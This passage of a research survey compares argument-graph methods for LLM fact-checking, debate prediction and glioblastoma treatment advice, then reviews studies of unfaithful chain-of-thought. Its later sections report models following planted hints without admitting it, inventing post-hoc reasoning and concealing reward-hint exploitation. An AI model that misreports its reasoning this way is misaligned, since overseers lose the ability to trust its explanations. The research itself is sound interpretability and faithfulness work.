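In ArgRAG, a user can dispute a passage's score or its label. In one example with three passages, the user cuts one study's score to 0.1 and raises an opposing study's to 0.9, which lowers the claim's score to 0.46 and reverses the verdict. But the contestability proofs cover only trees, so they don't apply to ArgRAG's graphs.

Zhu and colleagues tested ArgRAG on PubHealth, a set of public health claims, with passages from a 2018 copy of Wikipedia. They also tested it on RAGuard, which contains claims by US presidential candidates and evidence from Reddit discussions. The figures show accuracy with ten passages.

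| Model and dataset | No retrieval | Plain retrieval | ArgRAG |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, PubHealth | 0.826 | 0.735 | 0.838 |
| GPT-4o mini, PubHealth | 0.840 | 0.722 | 0.855 |
| GPT-4.1 mini, PubHealth | 0.838 | 0.670 | 0.898 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, RAGuard | 0.768 | 0.697 | 0.804 |
| GPT-4o mini, RAGuard | 0.771 | 0.713 | 0.813 |
| GPT-4.1 mini, RAGuard | 0.725 | 0.716 | 0.804 |

Plain retrieval made the models worse in every row, so outperforming it shows little. ArgRAG's gain over no retrieval, between one and eight points, is the better measure of what it achieved. Some of its advantage over plain retrieval may come from discarding irrelevant passages and falling back on a direct answer, which needs no argument graph. The links between passages also helped, especially on RAGuard, where sources often conflict. Using the search tool's relevance scores as base scores did worse than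 starting every passage at 0.5.

### Choosing between several answers

*ARGORA* (2026), by Jin, Kim and colleagues, mainly at the South Korean university KAIST, handles questions with more than two possible answers. Three copies of a model each propose an answer, then argue for and against the proposals. Each proposal gets its own argument graph, and the proposal with the highest final strength wins. To control repetition, ARGORA discards a new argument if it is too similar to one already in the graph.

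With GPT-4o mini and DF-QuAD, ARGORA beat the best simple method on four of seven benchmarks, tied on one and fell about half a point short on two. The simple methods were a single answer and a vote among three answers, with or without step-by-step reasoning. The largest gain was on TruthfulQA, from 0.826 to 0.882. On six of the seven benchmarks, when the proposals disagreed, the arguments corrected wrong initial choices more often than they overturned right ones. ARGORA used far more model calls than a vote among three answers, so some of its gain may come from the extra computation.

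One feature of ARGORA makes its explanations less faithful. A judge model reads the discussion without seeing the graph and rates its confidence in each answer. If it prefers a different answer and is confident enough, the system looks for a link in the graph whose removal would produce the judge's answer, and may delete it. The edited graph then supports the new verdict, even though the system deleted the link because the judge disagreed with the outcome and not because anyone found a fault in the argument. Jin and colleagues record each override in a report, so a careful reader can detect it. Overrides make the graph harder to trust, yet under DF-QuAD they changed accuracy by only half a point or less on every benchmark.

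### Predicting the outcome of debates

The least favourable results for ArgLLMs and ArgRAG come from Han and colleagues at the Chinese Academy of Sciences. In November 2026, they compared both systems with simpler methods and with two of their own, using a newer model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Their first group of tests contains 2,186 yes-or-no questions about six kinds of debate. For example, the system reads a Supreme Court transcript and decides whether the petitioner wins, or reads an exchange on the Reddit forum ChangeMyView and decides whether a reply changed the original poster's mind.

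Their method for debates, Qnt-Arg, creates one agent per speaker. The agent reads what that speaker said, writes an argument from the speaker's perspective and states which side it favours. A model then scores the argument for validity and for relevance to the point it is linked to. The relevance score becomes the weight of the link, as in the weighted graphs that Yin and colleagues studied. The claim's starting score comes from Perplexity Decider, a decision model that returns a probability for each permitted answer instead of writing text.

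| Debates | DeepSeek asked directly | ArgLLM, depth 1 | Decision model alone | Qnt-Arg, depth 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChangeMyView | 68.5% | 62.1% | 70.3% | 70.9% |
| DebateArt (online debates) | 70.2% | 61.7% | 77.7% | 76.6% |
| CEDAR (Chinese debates) | 58.3% | 51.7% | 66.5% | 67.9% |
| IQ2 (debates before an audience) | 59.1% | 53.3% | 60.0% | 60.0% |
| Supreme Court | 77.0% | 64.6% | 76.6% | 81.0% |
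| Wikipedia deletion discussions | 97.4% | 87.4% | 97.8% | 97.8% |
| **All questions** | 74.4% | 65.7% | 77.0% | 78.4% |

The ArgLLM did worse than direct questioning on all six datasets, and adding a second layer of arguments lowered its overall accuracy to 64.6%. The comparison put it at a disadvantage in two ways. It started from a neutral claim score, the less accurate setting in most fact-checking tests, while Qnt-Arg started from the output of a strong decision model. Freedman and colleagues also designed the method for a different task. An ArgLLM scores arguments partly on whether they are true, but the side with the truer arguments does not always persuade an audience or a court.

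Han and colleagues removed parts of Qnt-Arg in turn, which makes it possible to estimate where the difference comes from.

| System, depth 2 | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| ArgLLM, neutral claim score | 64.6% |
| Qnt-Arg with a neutral claim score and one score per argument | 72.4% |
| The same, with a separate score for relevance | 74.8% |
| The same, with DeepSeek's own starting score | 75.3% |
| The same, with the decision model's starting score (full Qnt-Arg) | 78.4% |

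More than half of the improvement over the ArgLLM comes from the first step, in which the arguments follow what the speakers said. With a neutral claim score and relevance scored separately, the system matched the accuracy of DeepSeek's direct answers (74.4%). So starting with a neutral score doesn't always reduce accuracy, provided the arguments draw on good material.

The full system has a small lead over the decision model, with 31 more correct answers out of 2,186. The published accuracies imply that 22 of the 31 come from the Supreme Court cases. On those cases, taking the majority of five ordinary DeepSeek answers was more accurate than either, at 83.6%.

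### The formula against a language model as judge

A fixed formula makes the last step of the method faithful, but it might make worse decisions than a model that can read the arguments. Han and colleagues tested this by giving the arguments from Qnt-Arg to DeepSeek and asking it to decide. With only the text of the arguments, DeepSeek reached 73.9% at depth 2. When it was also given the links, all the scores and the decision model's starting score, it reached 75.1%. The formula reached 78.4% from the same graph.

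The language model was therefore less accurate than the starting score it had been given, which was right 77.0% of the time. DF-QuAD changes the verdict based on that score only if the arguments on one side are sufficiently stronger. The formula did not reduce accuracy in this test, so the weakness of ArgLLMs may lie in the earlier steps, where a model writes and scores the arguments.

In one IQ2 debate, on whether sport should accept performance-enhancing drugs, the decision model gave a 0.385 probability that the side in favour would gain more support. Two rebuttals in the second layer questioned whether the other side's emotional anecdotes would convert undecided voters. The claim's final strength was 0.526 with the rebuttals, which gave the correct answer, and 0.492 without them. A user could check this by setting the weights of two links to zero.

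### A second test of retrieved evidence

Han and colleagues also tested ArgRAG on three fact-checking datasets: CONFACT, in which web pages conflict; AVeriTeC; and DeepFact-Bench, for which they searched the web.

| Dataset and number of passages | No retrieval | Plain retrieval | ArgRAG | Qlt-Arg with filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CONFACT, 5 | 78.6% | 76.9% | 68.7% | 77.1% |
| CONFACT, 10 | 78.6% | 78.2% | 68.7% | 78.4% |
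| AVeriTeC, 5 | 68.0% | 76.5% | 63.5% | 78.0% |
| AVeriTeC, 10 | 68.0% | 78.0% | 62.3% | 80.5% |
| DeepFact-Bench, 5 | 84.0% | 84.4% | 81.0% | 87.5% |
| DeepFact-Bench, 10 | 84.0% | 83.0% | 79.5% | 84.0% |

ArgRAG scored 3 to 16 points below plain retrieval in all six settings, and also below the model with no evidence. This contradicts the results of Zhu and colleagues, although the models, claims and passages all differ. In the earlier tests, plain retrieval badly misled the models, so a stricter procedure could help a lot. DeepSeek lost little from conflicting pages and gained 8 to 10 points from the evidence on AVeriTeC, so replacing its judgement with a formula could do more harm. ArgRAG also starts every passage at 0.5, so unreliable pages get the same initial weight as reliable ones. Adding model-estimated scores and link weights recovered up to about six points, but ArgRAG still scored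 below plain retrieval.

Qlt-Arg, the second system from Han and colleagues, uses Dung's original kind of graph, which has attacks but no strengths. A decision model rates the credibility of each passage, and when two passages conflict, the more credible one attacks the other. The system works out which passages survive, and DeepSeek then answers with all the passages, their ratings and the list of survivors in its prompt. One question was whether a very spicy pepper had burned a hole through a man's esophagus. The headline of one report described a burn, but the body gave vomiting as the cause. The body was rated higher (0.62 against 0.40), so it defeated the headline, and DeepSeek changed its answer from "yes" to the correct "no".

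Qlt-Arg beat plain retrieval in all six settings, by 0.2 to 3.1 points, when a filter applied the graph only if at least one passage was defeated. Han and colleagues introduced the filter after analysing results on these same datasets, so the gains may be somewhat overstated. In 73% to 94% of cases with ten passages, none was defeated, so the graph had little to contribute.

Qlt-Arg achieves this gain in accuracy but loses the main advantage of an ArgLLM. Its graph is only an input to a language model, which makes the final decision and may disregard the graph. A user who corrects a credibility rating can change which passages remain, but has no guarantee about what the answer will be.

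### When arguments change the verdict

Han and colleagues counted the errors that Qnt-Arg corrected and introduced, grouped by the decision model's confidence in its answer. When confidence was at least 0.8, the arguments corrected 25 errors and introduced 33, which lowered accuracy in that group by 0.63 percentage points. The group must therefore contain about 1,270 of the 2,186 questions, so the arguments changed fewer than 5% of its verdicts. On the remaining 900 or so questions, they produced a net gain of 39 correct answers, or about four percentage points.

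This pattern could help a developer decide when to use arguments. If the starting model is confident and usually right, arguments add computation and a slight risk of new errors. They are more useful when the model is unsure, and the other experiments suggest that they also need to provide new information, such as a speaker's actual words or a recent article. Even then, a capable model may use the evidence better by reading it directly, as DeepSeek did with the passages that ArgRAG turned into a graph.

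Decisions are hard to contest when the decision model is confidently wrong. The user must either find an objection strong enough to outweigh the model's starting score or override that score, and the displayed arguments may have contributed little to the mistake.

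## A clinical case study of corrections that carry over to other patients

An ArgLLM builds a new graph for every case, so a doctor who corrects a bad argument about one frail patient may have to correct it again for the next.

*Argumentation for Explainable and Globally Contestable Decision Support with LLMs*, which Adam Dejl, Matthew Williams and Francesca Toni presented at the 2026 conference on knowledge representation (KR), introduces ArgEval, a system that addresses this problem. ArgEval builds its graphs before it receives any patient's details and reuses them for every patient, so a correction to a graph carries over to later patients. The researchers tested it on choosing treatments for glioblastoma, an aggressive brain tumour.

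### The definition of global contestability

A local correction changes one case, while a global correction also changes later ones. Under Dejl, Williams and Toni's definition, a globally contestable method needs a mechanism $M$ that people can interpret faithfully. When someone contests an aspect of $M$ because of a case $x$, the mechanism is updated to $M'$. This updated mechanism must be able to perform better than $M$ on other cases from the same distribution, according to a measure fixed in advance.

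The quality requirement is sensible, because a change that affects every later patient is worth making only if it helps them. But the definition requires only that a correction *can* lead to improvement, so a single successful correction satisfies it even if most corrections would make the system worse.

A chatbot with standing instructions does not meet the requirement for a faithful mechanism. If a hospital added a sentence to the chatbot's prompt, nobody could trace how the model used it, even though the sentence might improve the advice for every later patient.

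### From guidelines to a recommendation

ArgEval starts from documents that set out how to make a type of decision. For glioblastoma, the researchers used four clinical guidelines from European, American and British bodies, published between 2014 and 2025, and selected the relevant pages by hand. Software divided those pages into 67 passages. A language model then listed 179 treatments, arranged them in a hierarchy and linked each to the passages that mention it.

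The researchers kept nine treatments that appeared in at least three of the four guidelines and were not combinations, so ArgEval scores the possible parts of a treatment plan rather than the whole plan. The nine include surgery, two radiotherapy schedules and several kinds of chemotherapy. An oncologist confirmed that the list covers the most common single treatments, along with some less relevant ones.

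For each treatment, the language model reads the linked passages and writes any number of arguments for and against recommending it. The model scores each argument and describes the patients to whom the argument applies. It then converts that description into a formal condition that a program can check. If the condition needs new patient details, the model adds them to a shared list of definitions. The next table shows the graph for surgery. Performance status is a scale from 0 to 100 for how well a patient manages daily life.

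| Argument about surgery | Link | Base score | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete removal of the tumour goes with longer survival | Supports | 0.80 | Grade 4 tumour, safe to remove, performance status 70–100 |
| Surgery is the standard first treatment | Supports | 0.80 | Grade 4 tumour, safe to remove |
| Surgeons should take a biopsy if removal is unsafe | Attacks | 0.88 | Tumour involves a critical brain structure, or performance status is 49 or lower |
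| Trials in elderly patients found no survival benefit over biopsy | Attacks | 0.70 | Grade 4 tumour, age 65 or over |

When a patient arrives, the language model reads the case description and fills in the details on the shared list. A program then removes every argument whose condition the patient doesn't meet, together with any arguments attached to it, and DF-QuAD computes the treatment's score from the rest.

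One test patient is an 85-year-old man with a performance status of 90 and a tumour in the thalamus, deep in the brain. Surgeons can't safely remove the tumour, so both supporting arguments drop out. Both attackers apply, with a combined strength of $1 - 0.12 \times 0.30 = 0.964$. Surgery starts at 0.5 and ends at

$$0.5 - 0.5 \times 0.964 = 0.018$$

Each patient's graph is still a tree, so the contestability proofs apply to it. An argument that supports surgery for one patient supports it for every patient it applies to, so lowering its score can never raise the score of surgery for anyone. A doctor who changes a score globally therefore knows which way the recommendations can move, but not whether the change is right for each patient.

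### Results on 360 written cases

Each test patient is a combination of four details that affect treatment: age, performance status, the tumour's location and the chemical state of a gene called MGMT. The researchers also included the patient's sex, which should make no difference. All possible combinations gave 360 cases, and a language model wrote a short description of each.

A set of rules, which an oncologist helped shape and then reviewed, labelled each treatment for each patient as "recommended", "maybe recommended" or "not recommended", producing 3,240 labels. An answer counts as correct if it agrees with the rules, which is a simpler standard than the judgement of several specialists or the outcome for a real patient.

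The label match rate is the share of scores that fall within the range for their label. The range is 0.5 to 1 for "recommended", 0.25 to 0.75 for "maybe recommended" and 0 to 0.5 for "not recommended". The researchers made the ranges overlap to reflect uncertainty in medicine. If the endpoints count, a score of exactly 0.5 matches all three labels, so a system that gave every treatment 0.5 would get a perfect rate. ArgEval can return 0.5 when none of its arguments apply to a patient.

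The ranking score, normalised discounted cumulative gain, measures how well a list places suitable treatments above unsuitable ones. It gives more credit for suitable treatments nearer the top, and a perfect ranking scores 1.

The researchers ran two open-weight models, gpt-oss-20b and Qwen3-30B. They compared ArgEval with two other methods, both of which had the guideline passages in their prompts. One asked the model directly for a score from 0 to 1, and the other was an ArgLLM adapted to build a new graph for every patient and treatment. Some variants of ArgEval and the adapted ArgLLM used a template that prompts the model to consider reasons against using the treatment in the patient, the treatment's net benefit, and whether an alternative would be better.

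| Method | gpt-oss-20b, label match | gpt-oss-20b, ranking | Qwen3-30B, label match | Qwen3-30B, ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct question | 0.8775 | 0.9578 | 0.8630 | 0.9527 |
| Adapted ArgLLM, four variants | 0.8429–0.8676 | 0.9629–0.9739 | 0.8216–0.8617 | 0.9735–0.9815 |
| ArgEval, neutral, depth 1 | 0.6910 | 0.9330 | 0.8812 | 0.9750 |
| ArgEval, neutral, depth 1, template | 0.8009 | 0.9654 | 0.8623 | 0.9389 |
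| ArgEval, neutral, depth 2 | 0.8485 | 0.9422 | 0.7886 | 0.9782 |
| ArgEval, neutral, depth 2, template | 0.7006 | 0.8514 | 0.8818 | 0.9771 |
| ArgEval, estimated, four variants | 0.4432–0.6923 | 0.8983–0.9480 | 0.6284–0.7694 | 0.8957–0.9138 |

The best ArgEval variant for Qwen3-30B beat direct questioning on both measures, but every variant for gpt-oss-20b had a lower label match rate than direct questioning. Letting the model estimate a treatment's starting score did badly throughout, although this usually helps in fact-checking. This is probably because ArgEval sets the score before it has any patient's details, so a generally good treatment starts with a high score even for patients who shouldn't have it.

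The spread between variants is a bigger concern than the averages. At depth 2, the template lowered gpt-oss-20b's label match rate by 15 percentage points and raised Qwen3-30B's by 9. All 360 patients share a single graph for each treatment, so one faulty graph can lower the match rate by up to 11 points. The paper reports one result per variant, and a model would write different graphs on a second attempt, so chance may explain much of the spread. A hospital would need its own labelled cases to check whether its graphs were good.

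ArgEval uses far fewer tokens than direct questioning or the adapted ArgLLM. With gpt-oss-20b, the depth-1 variant with a neutral start and the template used 1.2 million input tokens and 0.6 million output tokens, including those used to build the graphs. Direct questioning used 17.0 million and 6.6 million, and the adapted ArgLLM used at least 80 million and 20 million. ArgEval uses fewer because the language model processes each patient's description only once, to extract the details. Direct questioning used a separate prompt for each treatment, so asking about all nine at once would have narrowed the gap.

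### Correcting the advice for one patient

To test contestation, Dejl, Williams and Toni deliberately chose a variant with moderate results, the one for gpt-oss-20b with a label match rate of 0.8009. In its advice for the 85-year-old man, two of the nine scores were wrong, those for surgery and for the longer radiotherapy schedule. The longer schedule gives a dose of 60 grays (Gy) over 30 sessions, and the shorter one gives 40 Gy over 15.

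| Treatment | Correct label | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radiotherapy, 40 Gy | Recommended | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Radiotherapy, 60 Gy | Not recommended | 0.51 | 0.50 |
| Surgery | Not recommended | 0.51 | 0.02 |
| Temozolomide (chemotherapy) | Recommended | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Alternating electric fields | Not recommended | 0.48 | 0.48 |

The other four treatments scored 0.23 or less both times.

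The graph for 60 Gy had two attackers, which correctly pointed out that the shorter schedule usually suits elderly patients better. Four supporters outweighed them by arguing that 60 Gy suits patients with good performance status. The researchers lowered the supporters from 0.93, 0.92, 0.88 and 0.87 to 0.75 each, and raised the attackers from 0.85 and 0.80 to 0.97 and 0.90. Under DF-QuAD, the combined strengths and final scores are:

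| | Combined support | Combined attack | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 0.9999 | 0.9700 | 0.5150 |
| After | 0.9961 | 0.9970 | 0.4995 |

The researchers changed all six scores by 0.10 to 0.18, but the treatment's score moved by less than 0.02. Each side has several strong arguments, so their combined strengths are both close to 1 and almost cancel. Neither half of the correction would have been enough alone, since raising only the attackers' scores gives 0.501 and lowering only the supporters' scores gives 0.513.

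The score of 0.4995 counts as correct because it is just below 0.5. But a doctor reading the new list would see 60 Gy and temozolomide both at 0.50, although the patient should have temozolomide and not 60 Gy. The label match rate for this patient is now perfect, but the advice on these two treatments is hardly clearer than before.

Setting four different arguments to 0.75 also suggests that the researchers were aiming for a particular total more than reassessing each argument. A doctor's real objection would probably be that good performance status doesn't justify 60 Gy at age 85. The conditions are part of the graph, so the doctor could restrict the four supporters to younger patients. The two attackers, at their original scores, would then lower the score for 60 Gy to 0.015 for this man.

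The error about surgery had a different source. ArgEval already had suitable arguments against operating, but the language model failed to infer from "thalamus" that they applied. Because the arguments were right, the researchers rewrote two definitions on the shared list of patient details instead of disputing the arguments. One definition now specifies that removal is not possible if the tumour has spread into deep structures such as the thalamus, and the other lists the thalamus and brainstem as critical structures.

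This second fix is an instruction to a language model, so the proofs don't cover it. A doctor can still check its effect more easily than an ordinary prompt's, by seeing whether the model has filled in "safe to remove" correctly. But the new definition also contains a medical rule that has no score and no attacking arguments. A specialist who disagreed with the rule would have to find it in a list of definitions, outside the argument graph.

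Together, the fixes moved temozolomide from fourth place to second. The ranking score divides the credit for the actual order by the credit for the best possible order. A suitable treatment in position $i$ earns $1/\log_2(i+1)$, so this patient's score before the correction was

$$\frac{1 + 1/\log_2 5}{1 + 1/\log_2 3} = \frac{1.431}{1.631} = 0.877$$

and afterwards it was 1.

### The effect on the other patients

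Across all 360 patients, the label match rate rose from 0.8009 to 0.8784, and the ranking score rose from 0.9654 to 0.9775. The number of matching labels rose from 2,595 to 2,846, a gain of 251, of which two were for the 85-year-old man and 249 were for other patients. Making the same corrections to an ordinary ArgLLM's graphs for this man could have fixed only his two labels. The experiment shows that reading one patient's graphs can reveal faults that affect many other patients, and that correcting the shared graphs and definitions can fix them for many patients at once.

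The size of the gain depends a lot on how the researchers built the test. Two thirds of the patients have tumours in the thalamus or brainstem, so the clearer definitions could have corrected up to 240 labels for surgery alone. The paper doesn't separate the effects of the two fixes. The patients also differ in only a few details, and each has a counterpart of the opposite sex who should get the same advice. Real patients vary more, so a correction prompted by one patient would probably apply to a smaller share of the others.

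The researchers chose both the variant and the patient, and they knew the correct labels. A doctor without those labels would have to notice the bad advice, trace it to the right part of the system and find a change that helps. No independent clinician tried this, and the researchers leave user studies to future work. One successful correction doesn't show how often corrections succeed.

Direct questioning matched 2,843 labels without any correction, three fewer than the corrected ArgEval. A fairer comparison would give the directly questioned model the same help, for example by adding to its prompt the two clarifications about surgery and a sentence on radiotherapy for older patients, but the researchers did not run this test. With gpt-oss-20b, ArgEval's demonstrated advantages over direct questioning are lower cost, better ranking after correction and a record of what changed. Its label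 match rate is not meaningfully higher.

### Stopping a bad correction from spreading

Wrong corrections also carry over to later patients. If a doctor lowers the score of a sound argument after one unusual case, ArgEval will use the lowered score for every later patient to whom the argument applies. The gain of 251 labels is a net figure, so the fixes may also have made some correct labels wrong.

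Hospitals already have this problem with older software that gives doctors alerts and advice. Wright, Hickman and colleagues (2016) found in *Analysis of clinical decision support system malfunctions* that faults in such systems are widespread, often last a long time and often go unnoticed. Accidental edits to rules caused some of them. Alerts that failed to appear were especially hard to detect, and a suitable treatment that drops down ArgEval's list could be just as hard to notice.

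One safeguard is to reject any correction that changes the outcome of a case people have already settled. *Learning to Contest Argumentative Claims* (De Angelis, Proietti and Toni, 2025) builds this into a system that learns rules from examples. In the paper's version of the loan problem, the system has learned from two applicants, Claudia, who should get a loan, and Bob, who shouldn't. Its rules are to lend to employed people without career breaks. Jo, who took maternity leave, contests her refusal. The system keeps its rules but adds an exception, so that maternity leave no longer counts as a break. Jo gets the loan, Claudia keeps hers and Bob's refusal stands. The exception also covers later applicants who have taken maternity leave.

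De Angelis and colleagues prove that a revision of this kind exists whenever relearning the rules from scratch could satisfy all the old and new examples. If the rules allow several consistent sets of conclusions, the proof guarantees only that at least one set gets every example right. In tests on six datasets, revising the rules was much faster than relearning them. On a mushroom dataset, each revision took less than 12 seconds, while relearning took about eight to ten minutes. The tests measured time and the number of rules, not accuracy on new cases, so they don't show whether the revised rules would meet the quality requirement for global contestability.

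Dejl, Williams and Toni don't describe such a check for ArgEval, but one would be easy to add for changes to scores. A hospital could store each patient's extracted details, recompute every past recommendation without a language model, and list the ones that a proposed change would alter. Checking changes to definitions would take more work, because the language model would have to reread the patients' descriptions and might extract other details differently the second time.

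In *How to bring generative AI to oncology practice*, Truhn and Kather (2026) call for similar controls when hospitals update AI systems, including tests for new errors and a traceable approval process. They also recommend silent studies, in which researchers compare the system's advice with the decisions of specialist panels without showing the advice to clinicians. A silent study could test a global correction on real patients before it influenced anyone's treatment.

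Protecting settled cases can preserve wrong decisions. The method of De Angelis and colleagues doesn't yet allow a new example to contradict an old one, so a person who changes their mind about Bob cannot use it to reverse his refusal. Medical guidelines also change, so a hospital that never let a correction alter an approved case would eventually protect outdated advice.

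## Whether the arguments show how the model reasoned

An argument graph can fully explain how the formula reached a verdict from the arguments and their scores, but it doesn't show why the language model wrote those arguments or gave them those scores. Correcting the graph changes what the formula computes, for one patient or for many, but doesn't reveal this either.

### Explaining the verdict and explaining the model

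The Imperial group's claim of faithfulness is about the verdict. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin wrote that models people can read directly "provide their own explanations, which are faithful to what the model actually computes", and Freedman and colleagues apply this to argument graphs. *Argumentation for Explainable and Globally Contestable Decision Support with LLMs* likewise calls explanations drawn from the graphs "faithful by construction".

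This claim leaves out how the model arrives at its argument scores. A decision tree for loans would have the same gap if it branched on a neural network's rating of the applicant. "Refused, because your rating was 0.55 and the minimum is 0.6" would faithfully explain the tree's output, but the applicant still wouldn't know why the rating was 0.55. If the tree branched on income instead, the applicant could check the figure against payslips.

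Freedman and colleagues hold chain of thought to a stricter standard than their own method. They object that its written steps may not match the model's real reasoning, but they credit the ArgLLM because its verdict follows from its arguments. They don't test whether those arguments and their scores match the model's real reasoning. Some forms of chain of thought also meet the easier standard. In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) describes a method in which a model translates a question into a program and a computer runs it to get the answer. The answer is faithful to the program by construction, although the model's reasons for writing that program remain hidden. *Structural Chain-of-Thought* (2026) uses reinforcement learning to train models to write their reasoning as a computational graph, and reports that their answers then depend much more on the graph. This strengthens the same link between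 written reasoning and answer that an ArgLLM's formula already guarantees.

Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, call an explanation faithful if it identifies all the causally important factors and correctly describes how they led to the decision. They suggest testing a single step by replacing it with its logical negation. If the answer stays the same, the step was irrelevant. In an ArgLLM, if someone negated every argument in the cough example after the scoring step, the claim would still end at 0.36. The wording affects the verdict only through the scores, and the language model sets the scores in a way nobody can read.

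### How a bias could enter unseen

The writing prompt has the model argue both sides regardless of what it would answer if asked directly, so an argument shows only that the model could produce it. A strong objection in the graph is not evidence that the model gave the point any weight.

The verdict depends mainly on the argument scores, and the scoring prompt asks for a percentage without a reason. For arguments in the first layer, the prompt also contains the claim. A model that would call the claim true can therefore rate the supporting argument higher just because it supports the claim. The verdict would then be the model's direct answer with two arguments displayed beside it. ArgLLMs with a neutral claim score do better than guessing, but they could do so even if the scores reflected the model's opinion of the claim rather than the quality of the arguments. Using an estimated claim score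 explicitly adds that opinion to the calculation.

A small bias is enough to change a close verdict. Suppose a fair scorer would give the supporter 0.70 and the attacker 0.75. From a neutral start, the claim ends at

$$0.5 + 0.5 \times (0.70 - 0.75) = 0.475$$

and the verdict is "false". If a hidden preference raises the supporter to 0.80, the claim ends at 0.525 and the verdict is "true". Not a word of either argument has changed. A reader who sees 80% and 75% has little basis for insisting that the supporter deserves 70%.

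Zhou and colleagues warn that someone could deliberately build a scoring method that favours an agenda and use the resulting graphs to persuade people. They ask anyone who presents an ArgLLM's output to be open about how it scores arguments. A graph with rigged scores would still be faithful by construction, as were the graphs in their experiments whose scores were close to noise. Disclosure helps against deliberate rigging, but developers can't disclose a bias that nobody has noticed.

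### Overriding a score without knowing its cause

A defender of the method can reply that the cause of a bad score doesn't matter. Dejl and colleagues describe the slider in ArgLLM-App as a way for users to enter the confidence they consider correct. In the StrategyClaim example, lowering the fallacious argument's score from 0.9 corrected the verdict, whatever had produced that score.

This reply is strongest when the user sets every score. If the claim's own score is neutral, the model's ratings and any bias in them then have no effect on the verdict. The user has to rate two arguments at depth 1, six at depth 2 and 72 in the largest graph that ArgLLM-App generates. But the user is then judging the claim alone, and the model only supplies arguments. That may be a good way to use a language model, but the user is hardly overseeing the model's judgement.

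Most users would presumably change only the scores that look wrong. They would catch a fallacy, which is visible in the text, but miss a sound-looking argument whose score is ten points too high. Adjusting scores also doesn't help with an argument the model left out. If a graph about a medicine includes an objection about its cost but omits a dangerous side effect, only a user who already knows about the side effect can add it.

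Some biases are invisible in any single case. Suppose a model scores arguments in favour of lending five points lower when the applicant is a woman. Each graph would look reasonable, and each applicant would see only her own. An auditor could find the pattern by running each application twice, changing only the applicant's sex, and comparing the scores. Numbers in fixed places are easier to compare than free text. But the auditor needs permission to run many cases, which a person contesting one decision rarely has.

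### Planted cues in chain of thought

Nobody appears to have published a direct test of whether hidden influences affect the arguments or scores in an ArgLLM. Researchers have published many such tests of chain of thought. They typically plant a cue in the prompt, find the cases where it changes the model's answer, and check whether the written reasoning mentions it.

An early example is *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Turpin and colleagues, 2023). The researchers reordered the options in multiple-choice examples so that the correct answer was always in the same position, such as B. As Barez and colleagues recount, GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 then often chose that position for new questions and wrote detailed reasoning defending wrong answers. Accuracy fell by as much as 36%, and the reasoning never mentioned the pattern.

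In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen and colleagues tested newer models trained to reason at length before answering. They added six kinds of hint to multiple-choice questions. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time. According to Young, the researchers also found that when reinforcement learning led models to exploit hints for reward, the models mentioned doing so in less than 2% of cases.

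Young repeated the experiment on 12 open-weight models with 498 questions. Every hint pointed to a wrong answer. Young counted a hint as influencing a model only if the model switched to the hinted answer after seeing it, which happened 10,276 times. Another language model, Claude Sonnet 4, judged whether the reasoning acknowledged the hint.

| Hint | Acknowledged when it changed the answer |
|---|---|
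| "You gave this answer in an earlier conversation" | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor favours this answer | 53.9% |
| The question's metadata lists this answer | 69.9% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% |
| Someone obtained this answer without authorisation | 79.4% |

The overall acknowledgement rate was 69.7%, with models ranging from 39.7% to 89.9%. DeepSeek-R1 reached 74.8%, almost double the figure from Chen and colleagues. Young suggests that more explicit hints, changes to the model and a broader definition of acknowledgement explain the difference. Judging the same responses differently gave an overall rate of 82.6%. The rates therefore depend heavily on the method, but every version of the test found many influenced answers in which the model did not acknowledge the hint.

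Young also searched the models' reasoning and final answers separately for keywords, and found hints in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the final answers. In an ArgLLM, a modern model may likewise reason at length before it returns a percentage, and the user sees only the percentage. A developer could let users read that reasoning, which would probably expose some, but not all, of the influences on the percentage.

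Models are less likely to mention an influence when they have to infer it. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, gave 15 open-weight models evidence of a user's preferences, such as political leanings, and asked for help with a related question. The evidence was either in the user's message or in material returned by a software tool, and it either stated the preference or only implied it, for instance through emails or browsing history. All 15 models were less likely to write that they were tailoring the answer when the evidence came from a tool and when it was only implied. The share of answers that followed the preference without any such statement was 3 to 21 percentage points higher when the evidence came from a tool than when it was in the user's message. An instruction to attribute information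 to its source narrowed this gap for seven models and widened it for four.

Gema and colleagues then asked GPT-5.6-Luna to detect the tailoring from the conversation. With access to the reasoning, it scored between 0.71 and 0.73 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Access to the reasoning raised its scores by at most 0.019. ArgLLMs that draw on uploaded or retrieved documents get much of their information indirectly, so a slant in those documents could be similarly hard to trace.

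Barez and colleagues suggest that such results arise because a language model processes many things in parallel, while a written explanation is a single line of steps. In one experiment they cite, researchers traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. The model combined a rough estimate with a calculation, but when asked how it got the answer, it described the standard method of carrying digits. In another experiment, a prompt suggested that the answer to a trigonometry problem was 4, and a model worked backwards from 4 to invent the steps. An ArgLLM asked to justify a score of 0.9 could invent an account in the same way, so adding a reason to each score wouldn't necessarily make the scores faithful.

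Many researchers nevertheless treat written reasoning as a record of what a model did. Barez and colleagues had GPT-4o classify 1,000 recent papers on chain of thought and found that 217 treated the reasoning this way to support a central claim. Among papers on medical AI, 14 out of 35 did so.

### Omitted influences and false explanations

Zaman and Srivastava (2025) defended chain of thought in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, a reply to the July 2025 paper by Barez and colleagues. They argued that reasoning which omits a hint may be incomplete without being false. They tested three small models with three kinds of hint. By the usual measure, at least 80% of the answers influenced by a hint had unfaithful reasoning. But when they replaced that reasoning with three dots, the answer changed in more than 20% of cases in many settings, and in up to 60% in one. The written steps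 had therefore contributed to those answers, even though they left out the hint.

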